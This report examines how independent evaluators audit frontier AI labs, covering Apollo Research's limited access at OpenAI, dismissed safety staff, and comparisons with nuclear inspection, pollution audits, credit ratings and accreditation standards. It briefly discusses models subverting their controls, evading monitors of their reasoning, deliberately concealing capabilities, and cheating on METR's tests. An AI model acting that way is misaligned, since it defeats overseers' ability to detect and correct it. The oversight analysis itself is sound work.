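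Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the dispute. Apollo Research had planned two stages, and OpenAI's announcement listed the access only for the first, so OpenAI may intend to widen access later. Meinke, however, was describing the whole assessment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo Research had earlier said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research accepted those terms as a compromise and, by its own account, received less than had been agreed.

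If Meinke is right about the scope, most of the assessment can't be done. Apollo Research was to examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would be able to detect it.

Records from one part of one model's training are relevant to the first claim and perhaps the fourth, but they can't show what models did in internal use. Even the first claim would be difficult to support. Suppose a lab trains a model in ten stages, one of which rewards subversion. An evaluator who sees a single stage, chosen at random, has a one in ten chance of seeing that stage. If the lab chooses, the chance may be lower. In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient to assess the claims.

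This disagreement became public less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo Research could describe the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo Research considers essential. But Chen's reaction suggests that using that right can damage the relationship that future access depends on.

### What other labs have done

Anthropic has the better record on access so far. It gave METR deep access on its premises before the September pledges, but later redacted most of METR's most informative evidence. OpenAI has the better publication terms because it has promised Apollo Research narrower grounds for redaction, but Apollo Research has yet to publish anything under them.

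The effects of the posts by Musk, Hassabis and Nadella are harder to judge. Google and Meta took part in METR's four-lab pilot early in 2026, so they had shared internal information with an evaluator before anyone made a pledge.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's promise, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating it from outside. Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

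OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

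The three researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed it to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its latest model, Astra.

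Each also gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI had explained, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI gave Wang a reason unrelated to outside evaluators, which was access to an executive's email. Wang said that the company had granted the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not completed a later request to remove it.

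The accounts of Korbak's dismissal may be less contradictory than they look, because talking to METR could have been Korbak's job and Korbak could still have broken a rule about what to share or how. A company can also enforce a vague rule selectively, against people who annoy it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened without knowing what Korbak shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish such details about former employees, but it could show the evidence to someone independent.

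Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral. The case shows that nobody outside OpenAI has the job of finding out whether the company punished anyone for helping an evaluator, though it doesn't prove that the company did.

### Why it matters to staff who talk to evaluators

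Embedded evaluators need employees to speak candidly, because records can leave out the context needed to interpret them. For example, a monitoring log may show no alarms, while an engineer knows that somebody switched the monitor off for a week. The engineer has little to gain personally from mentioning this and could lose a great deal.

The dismissals raised that risk in employees' minds, whatever the real reasons were. OpenAI's staff could see that METR's main technical contact had lost their job, and that Korbak blamed the dealings with METR. They couldn't see which rule Korbak had broken, so they had no reliable way to avoid the same mistake. The safest course would be to say as little as possible. The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before.

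The pilot's rules do little to remove this fear. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, OpenAI will hear about it before any real conversation starts. Pre-approved employees can speak, but OpenAI knows who they are, and if there are only a few it could probably guess who revealed something. A protected channel to evaluators would help, as would written rules listing what employees may share without asking. Those rules would also protect OpenAI by making leaks easier to distinguish from ordinary cooperation.

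The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting evaluators' access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, and gave it a substantial assignment in November. Apollo Research complains of limited access, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused this.

### More information, more dependence

An embedded evaluator relies less on what a lab chooses to report. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it learned of internal incidents because OpenAI mentioned them. METR can now search the records of a training run at OpenAI for incidents that the company's monitors may have missed. This access makes an evaluator more independent because it can find things the lab would not have thought, or wanted, to disclose.

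In most other ways the evaluator becomes more dependent on the lab. It works on the lab's premises and devices, with staff the lab has approved, and needs the lab's agreement to see anything more. A company can normally record what people open on devices it supplies, so the lab could learn which problems an evaluator is pursuing before the evaluator reaches a conclusion. Working beside the lab's staff for months may also make evaluators more sympathetic to them, even if nobody applies pressure.

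Evaluators' need for the labs' goodwill may affect their independence most. Transluce will write its first report while hoping for broader access in early 2027. Apollo Research was still negotiating its access in December, after its pilot had begun.

Embedded evaluators are therefore better informed than other evaluators but, under the current terms, not more independent overall. When they report a fault, the finding deserves a lot of weight, because they have seen good evidence and have a reason to soften what they report. Their reassurances deserve less weight, particularly when the lab chose which records they saw.

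### What nuclear inspectors have that AI evaluators don't

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. A plant usually has two or more, and they work in on-site offices that the company must provide free of charge. Inspectors can therefore work on site and stay independent of the company, provided it can't remove them or decide what they see.

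Resident inspectors are government employees. The plant's owner doesn't choose them and can't remove them after a bad report. Federal rules give them immediate access on the same terms as regular plant employees, once they meet security and radiation safety requirements. This is close to the access Altman promised, but inspectors have a legal right to it. The rules also forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived, whereas Apollo Research has to tell OpenAI before it speaks to someone new.

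The inspectors are also backed by a regulator that can fine the owner or order the plant to shut down. It publishes most inspection reports. Federal law forbids the owner from punishing employees who take safety concerns to the regulator. An employee in Korbak's position at a nuclear plant could ask the Labor Department to investigate a dismissal, and might get the job back. The regulator also reassigns inspectors after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

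Legal powers don't guarantee good inspection. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors were on site. The regulator's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced a decision to let the plant keep running before an inspection. Nuclear inspectors also have detailed technical standards to enforce, while AI evaluators are still working out what to measure.

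Labs could copy some of the nuclear arrangements by contract. OpenAI could agree to guarantee access for a fixed period, reject individual evaluators only for stated security reasons, and let any employee speak to evaluators in confidence. These terms would make it much harder to obstruct an evaluator during an assessment. But OpenAI could still decline to renew the contract, while a nuclear plant's owner has to accept inspectors for as long as it runs the reactor.

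## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

The owners of American nuclear plants pay most of the cost of inspecting them, through fees the regulator charges. But they can't choose their inspectors or stop paying after a bad report. Examiners in many other industries, and some AI evaluators, work for clients who can do both. Researchers have studied the effects of this arrangement in pollution control, medicine and finance for decades.

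### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their environmental audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Under the usual system, the plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for a false report. Despite these rules, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical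 textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The study covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
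- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the usual system. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

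The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

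Because the new system combined several changes, the experiment can't show the effect of central payment alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still skipped the measurements. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have continued to bring in work. The experiment shows that better incentives can make a largely dishonest system much more honest, but a central fund might have achieved little by itself.

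### Drug trials

Medicine has far more data on this question but no comparable experiment. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked well, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. They had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harm.

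Some of this gap may arise without bias, because companies tend to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. In one analysis, 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 50% of government-funded ones, according to Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*. But the industry-funded trials tended to come later in a drug's development, when researchers already knew more about whether it worked.

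Oostrom's research, described in Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, largely avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same two drugs. A drug did better in the trials its own manufacturer had funded. Differences in dose, length and patients explained little of the gap, but publication bias, the tendency for unfavourable trials to stay unpublished, helped explain it. A company can therefore build a flattering record without anyone falsifying a result, much as a lab could gain on Arena by publishing only its best variant.

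The choice of test matters too. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, and an equivalence trial tests whether the two perform about the same. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* found that 55 of 57 industry-funded trials with these designs gave the result the sponsor wanted. An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, gives inappropriate comparison treatments as another explanation for such results.

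Ordinary quality checks may miss all this. In Cochrane's review, sponsored studies scored about as well as other studies on standard checks of method and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Someone reading a lab's system card has a similar problem, since a competently run test may still be the wrong test, and the summary may be more favorable than the data justify.

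Sharing the cost with another funder might help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded entirely by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. This is weak evidence, though, because the other funders may have chosen to study more uncertain treatments.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but the two largest agencies switched to charging borrowers, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. This let researchers compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

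Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying S&P. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers instead. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved issuers roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

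Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers another explanation for the same rise. A borrower that hires an agency may give it more private information, so the higher ratings may have been better informed. Bonsall found that after agencies began charging borrowers, their ratings predicted defaults more accurately and promptly relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Both explanations could be true, because a closer relationship could give the agency better information and also lead it to treat the borrower more favourably. AI evaluators face the same trade-off when they accept a lab's terms in return for deeper access.

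In India, a 2010 rule made credit rating agencies disclose which borrowers also bought other services from them, such as consulting. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) found that an agency rated these customers about 0.3 notches higher than other agencies rated the same companies. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+.) Better information can't easily explain the higher ratings, because companies that had bought other services later defaulted more often than companies with the same rating that hadn't. Firms that sell safeguards to a lab while publicly assessing it have a similar conflict.

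Some American loan contracts raise the borrower's interest rate when its credit rating falls, which gives a more direct measure of what a client stands to lose. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that the more a downgrade would cost the borrower, the less likely the agency was to make one. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost lowered the chance of a downgrade by 26%, and the effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

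The researchers tested several innocent explanations. Borrowers might have chosen these loans because they expected to do well, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared the same loan at different times. Borrowers might have hidden bad news, but agencies were still reluctant to downgrade borrowers after a collapse in commodity prices that everyone could see. Any one of these results might have another explanation, but one that fits them all would be hard to find.

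The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the agency's conflict of interest, because they charged more when it was greater. Investors who bought the loans later mostly did not demand the same premium. The public and most regulators are more like the later investors, since they see an AI evaluation's result but often know little about how the evaluator and the lab arrived at it.

Changing the payer can also introduce a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which the paying client's investment position influenced the rating. Scrutiny from more sophisticated investors reduced the effect.

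### Enron and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Refusing to approve Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk, so the consulting more than doubled the revenue Andersen stood to lose. Enron collapsed in 2001 after its accounts turned out to have hidden large debts and losses, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. American law then severely restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, that restriction seems to be working so far.

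The Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, and Boeing's employees certified much of the 737 MAX. Many of the employees who did this work reported undue pressure. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died.

Formally, these employees were acting for the regulator when they certified a part. But Boeing paid their salaries and could influence their careers, and it wanted the aircraft approved on schedule. An AI evaluator embedded at a lab has at least some protection from this pressure because its staff have a different employer, but it lacks a regulator's authority to withhold approval.

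Both cases show that pressure on an examiner can come through a side business or a salary as well as through the examination fee. They are famous because they ended badly, so we can't infer from them how often such conflicts of interest distort an examination.

### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that refuses a lab's money has adopted only one part of the Gujarat reform.

| Part of the Gujarat reform | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation |
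|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None for unreleased models; the lab agrees to each evaluator |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Donations and government money, which some evaluators use instead of lab payments |
| Unannounced repeat checks | Occasional second tests by another evaluator, if the lab allows access |
| Pay linked to accuracy | None; often nobody knows the right answer |

The lack of random assignment probably matters most. A Gujarat auditor under the new system could report a violation without worrying whether the plant would hire it again. METR takes no cash from labs, but it still needs their permission to test the next unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues add that reports of safety incidents can bring a lab bad press, which gives evaluators who depend on its cooperation another reason to soften their conclusions. So an evaluator funded entirely by donations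 could still be biased towards labs, and one paid by a lab could be fairly independent if the lab had no say in choosing it.

Reputation should limit this bias, but only if people find out about mistakes. In a Penn State article discussing later research, Bonsall argues that rating agencies are "acting responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain". Borrowers default often enough for investors to compare an agency's ratings with what happened. AI catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk of a disaster from each new model at 1% when the true risk is 5%. After ten releases, there is still about a 60% chance that no disaster has happened and the evaluator's record looks perfect. Reputation works better for claims that outsiders can test soon after release, such as whether a filter blocks a known attack.

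AI tests also leave a lot of room for judgement. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) found that rating agencies favoured clients who brought them more business, especially on very complex deals. A pollution reading is easier to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. METR published them all, but a less careful evaluator could have picked the estimate its client preferred and defended the method as reasonable.

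There are good reasons to expect AI evaluators to behave better than Gujarat's auditors did. The auditors competed mainly on price, often charging less than the work cost them. The best-known AI evaluators are few, publicly identifiable and hard to replace. Some of their staff and donors also fear an AI catastrophe, which could sometimes offset the pressure from labs, but two opposing biases don't reliably produce an accurate report.

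Someone also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity, and it did disconnect some. An evaluator's report on an AI model usually isn't backed by that kind of enforcement power.

### The missing measurement

The case that payment biases AI evaluators rests mostly on analogy, because the main studies of AI evaluation don't measure whether payment changes the findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the money but didn't test its effect on results. The Belfer Center counted how often labs publicly responded to findings, and Bansal and Maini simulated the tastes of annotators. Brundage and colleagues warn, based on financial auditing, that examinations can become a rubber stamp when examiners compete for contracts from the companies they examine. They also consider the evidence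 on other ways of paying examiners too limited to recommend one.

Researchers could use a method from Gujarat and compare the same evaluator's work under different payment arrangements. SecureBio charges some companies for its costs and assesses others for free, so its reports might show whether payment affects its assessments. The comparison would be weaker evidence than Gujarat's, because nobody chose at random which companies would pay.

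The larger obstacle is the small number of evaluations. Suppose unpaid evaluators miss or play down a serious problem in 20% of their reports, and paid ones do so in 30%. A study would need about 290 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced only about 166 outside evaluations. Even if labs had paid for half of them, a study that size could reliably detect only about a doubling, from 20% to 40%. Researchers would also have to repeat many of the tests to find out which problems the evaluators had missed.

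Repeat checks would be useful even without a comparison between payers. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests with the same access and publish how often its results differed. This would catch altered or careless results, although it wouldn't show whether the evaluator had chosen the right tests.

### When client payment works

Companies in most industries hire their own examiners. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Investors rely on audited accounts and credit ratings that the assessed companies pay for, which suggests that client payment doesn't always make the results worthless.

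Even the ratings that performed worst carried some information. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that among the mortgage-related securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings still defaulted less often over ten years. It argues that charging the issuer gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. The finding is a reasonable defence of ratings as a ranking, but a ranking can be right even if every rating is too generous. Someone deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release needs to know how risky it is, as well as how it ranks against other models.

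Outside supervision is one reason client payment can work tolerably. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, mandatory audits, standard contract terms and regulators partly offset the pressure to please the client. American auditors of public companies, for instance, answer to an oversight board that investigates and can fine them. Audits still have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts are right.

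Supervision has to include checking the work. Gujarat's usual system had strict rules, but the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, and auditors risked little by filing false reports. Penalties after a scandal may not be enough either. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that two large rating agencies became less lenient after settling with the American government over ratings from before the financial crisis, even though both had renewed their commitment to rating quality.

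Proper checking can be worth the money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on pollution control, and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

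## How do accredited testing laboratories stay impartial, and could AI evaluators do the same?

Manufacturers of many products pay for their own safety tests, much as Gujarat's factories paid for their own audits. Buyers can still have some confidence in the results if someone competent checks the tester. In most industries that check is accreditation, in which an authorised body formally recognises that a testing organisation is competent and impartial in carrying out specific tests. Frontier model evaluators have no equivalent yet, though accreditation of some related work has begun.

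### From a test to a certificate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a wireless router. A testing laboratory measures the router's radio emissions and reports the results. A certification body compares the results with the limits and decides whether the router conforms. An accreditation body periodically checks the laboratory by examining its records and watching its staff work.

Under international agreements, national accreditation bodies assess one another, and those that pass accept one another's accreditations, so a manufacturer often doesn't have to repeat a test in every country. UKAS, the British accreditation body, calls this principle "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Two organisations used to run the agreements, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced that it had combined their work from 1 January.

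Frontier AI has only the first part of this system. An evaluator tests the model, but the developer decides whether the results justify a release, and nobody is responsible for checking the evaluator.

### What the standard requires

Most accredited testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). Under this standard, a laboratory may take money from the company whose product it tests, but it must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its judgement. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, contracts, marketing and staff, and show how it eliminates or minimises each one.

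ISO/IEC 17025 takes its definition of impartiality from a related standard for certification bodies, but omits "independence" from that standard's list of words that convey the idea. A manufacturer can therefore own an accredited testing laboratory, provided the laboratory can show that the ownership doesn't affect its results. Under ISO/IEC 17025, METR would not have to refuse money from AI labs, and Apollo Research could go on charging them if it showed how it controlled the risk to its impartiality.

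The requirements on competence are more detailed. The testing laboratory has to specify the skills each job needs, authorise people for particular tasks and monitor how well they do them. It can claim to meet the standard only for the range of work it has documented. It also has to validate its methods by showing that each one suits its intended use. In the standard's example, a method for measuring nitrogen in water needs separate validation before anyone uses it on human serum. An AI evaluator would have to show that a test designed for chatbots still worked on agents.

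A testing laboratory must also make sure that equipment outside its permanent control meets the standard's requirements. This would be difficult for AI evaluators, who usually test a closed model on the developer's servers and have to trust that the developer has supplied the right version.

According to iTeh Standards' summary, other clauses cover technical records, measurement uncertainty, complaints and comparisons with other laboratories. One such comparison is a proficiency test, in which several laboratories measure the same or similar items and an organiser judges their results against criteria set beforehand.

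ISO/IEC 17025 does less to ensure that results are published. A testing laboratory must tell the client in advance what it intends to make public, and must normally keep everything else confidential. This does less harm in product regulation, where a certification body sees the results and can refuse a certificate. No equivalent body acts for the public in AI evaluation, so an evaluator could meet the standard in full and still publish nothing.

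### Security testing under Common Criteria

The closest parallel to AI evaluation is probably Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?* describes three parties. The vendor hires an accredited testing laboratory and gives it the product and supporting evidence. The laboratory evaluates the product, and the vendor can fix problems during the evaluation. A national scheme oversees the work and issues the certificate. According to NIAP (2023), which runs the American scheme, 31 nations recognise one another's evaluated products.

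The American scheme also scores its testing laboratories. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013) requires each laboratory to complete a commercial evaluation every year under NIAP's oversight. NIAP reviews the results and assigns points for any problems it finds, and the laboratory must stay below 12 points over two years. The vendor still chooses and hires the laboratory, but the laboratory knows that NIAP, which has no stake in the sale, will review its work.

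A checklist from NIST (2005) dealt with the conflict that arises when a company both builds and assesses a safeguard. No member of staff could develop a product, or consult on it, and then evaluate it. The rule applied to individuals, so a firm could apparently do both kinds of work if it used different people. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want a stricter rule for AI, under which an evaluator could not sell advice or repairs to any company it evaluates. (Two of the paper's authors work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, so they have a stake in how these rules turn out.)

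Common Criteria traditionally uses seven assurance levels to show how thoroughly evaluators examined a vendor's claims about a product. At the lowest level, they mainly test whether the product's security functions work as described, while at the highest they also check a formal mathematical treatment of its design. A product with a higher level may still be less secure than one with a lower level whose vendor made more ambitious claims. The American scheme, run by NIAP, now tests products against protection profiles, which are standard requirements for a type of product. NIAP considers this faster, cheaper and more predictable.

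Some doubts about the benefits remain after decades of experience. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a critic named Shapiro called the American scheme fundamentally sound but flawed because it had no feedback loop. Shapiro thought the evidence so far suggested "a waste of time and resources", but would have welcomed evidence to the contrary. The scheme has changed a lot since then, but AI evaluators could learn from the complaint. Unless someone compares evaluations with what later goes wrong, neither the evaluators nor their critics can show whether the evaluations help.

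### Levels of assurance for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which also indicate how far readers can rely on an examination, but these levels apply to a whole company's safety and security as well as to its models.

| Level | Typical length | A conclusion auditors might reach | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | They found no evidence of a particular dangerous capability | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
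| AAL-2, moderate | Months | They reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company kept an agreement, even if it was trying to cheat | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

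The rules on independence also get stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires little more than the usual disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 requires a waiting period for people who move between AI labs and auditors, and it requires auditors to have more than one source of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. ISO/IEC 17025 has no such rule. The stricter rule makes sense for AI because an AAL-3 auditor would depend on one company for years while looking for things it might want to hide.

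In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment. METR's autumn study of Anthropic had several of AAL-2's features, including months of work, staff interviews and internal data. But AAL-2 also calls for an accredited auditor, and METR could not have obtained a suitable accreditation anywhere. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when the paper appeared.

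### When the owner is the problem

Accreditation can fail if it focuses on a testing laboratory's competence and overlooks who controls it. Most electronic devices sold in the United States must meet Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits, and laboratories around the world test them. Radio World's *FCC Adopts New Rule to Protect Comms Sector From Foreign Adversaries* reports that the commission's earlier criteria were mainly about technical competence, not trustworthiness.

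The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025) now requires testing laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies to certify that no prohibited entity owns, controls or directs them, and to report anyone who holds 5% or more of their shares or votes. Prohibited entities are those the government considers a threat to national security, including foreign adversary governments such as China's. The FCC (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 testing laboratories.

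The FCC's announcement said that the 23 threatened national security but did not accuse them of falsifying results. The rule may have excluded some honest testing laboratories, but it lets the commission act before it can prove that an owner has interfered. The FCC has also begun to mix impartiality with trade policy. In April it proposed to stop recognising testing laboratories, whoever owns them, in countries that have no agreement to recognise American ones.

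The Justice Department also warned, as quoted in Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal, FCC Says* (2025), that testing laboratories have privileged access to sensitive intellectual property and that someone could use that access to collect information systematically. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI raises a similar concern. If evaluators had to report every owner with a stake of 5% or more, outsiders would at least know whether Anthropic still had a stake of that size in Goodfire.

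### What a score of 70% means

An accredited testing laboratory has to consider how uncertain its measurements are. AI evaluators could do the same, and for a simple test the arithmetic is easy. Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 independent questions correctly. The margin for a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 66% to 74%. The evaluator would need 2,000 questions to halve the margin.

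The calculation assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the test consists of 50 documents with ten questions about each, and a model that misinterprets a document tends to get most of the questions about it wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same document is 0.3, the margin of error almost doubles, to about 8 points.

A score's uncertainty also depends on what the score is supposed to represent. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions the set stands for. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST says the two can differ and need separate calculations. If a model always gets the same 350 questions right and the same 150 wrong, its score on those 500 is certain, but the margin of 4 points still applies to how it would do on similar questions it hasn't seen.

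Whether a model passes can depend on how the evaluator handles uncertainty. Suppose an AI lab has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 73% or more. The model scored 70%, but its true ability could well be above the limit. ISO/IEC 17025 calls the rule for accounting for this uncertainty a decision rule. Under a lenient rule, the model would pass because its score is below 73%. A cautious rule would require the whole uncertainty interval to be below 73%, so this model would need the safeguards. The evaluator and the AI lab should agree on the rule before the test, when neither knows which rule would favor the lab.

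Sampling error may be the smallest part of the problem. Extra tasks would not have settled how METR should count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example. A report modelled on those of accredited testing laboratories would therefore give much more than a score and a margin:

- the exact version of the model, its settings, the safeguards that were on and the dates of the test
- where the questions came from, and the evidence that they measure what the report claims
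- the harness, the prompts, the number of attempts and how often the grader agreed with human experts
- any departure from the planned method, including attempts the evaluator discarded
- sources of uncertainty other than sampling, with their likely size
- the decision rule, if the report says that the model passed
- which parts of the work others did, and who authorised the report
- a statement that the results apply only to the version tested

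### What evaluators could adopt now

Much of this needs no new science. Evaluators could keep complete records and state their uncertainty and any departures from their plans in every report, whether or not they are accredited.

They could also test the same model and compare results. Suppose two evaluators each use their own 500 questions on the same subject, and the model scores 70% with one and 76% with the other. The margins are 4.0 and 3.7 points. Measurement specialists often judge such a gap by dividing it by the combined margin:

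6 / √(4.0² + 3.7²) ≈ 1.1.

A result above 1 means the stated margins don't easily explain the gap, so at least one evaluator has probably overlooked something, such as harder questions or a harness that sometimes fails. An open-weight model would suit this exercise because every evaluator could run an identical copy. An organiser could also train a hidden fault into the model and see which evaluators found it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such test cases in evaluators' routine work where possible, so that evaluators can't make a special effort on them.

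The complaints procedure may be the most useful part for AI evaluators to copy. Under ISO/IEC 17025, any person or organisation, not only a client, can complain about a testing laboratory's results. Under a similar rule for AI evaluation, an AI company could contest an alarming finding and an outside researcher could contest a reassuring one. A testing laboratory also must not tell a client who gave it information about that client unless the source agrees. Such a rule would help employees who want to warn an embedded evaluator.

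### What doesn't transfer yet

AI evaluation still lacks stable methods. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only existing tests that a program or model can grade. It leaves out red teaming, agents, propensity evaluations and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, which make up a large part of frontier testing. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

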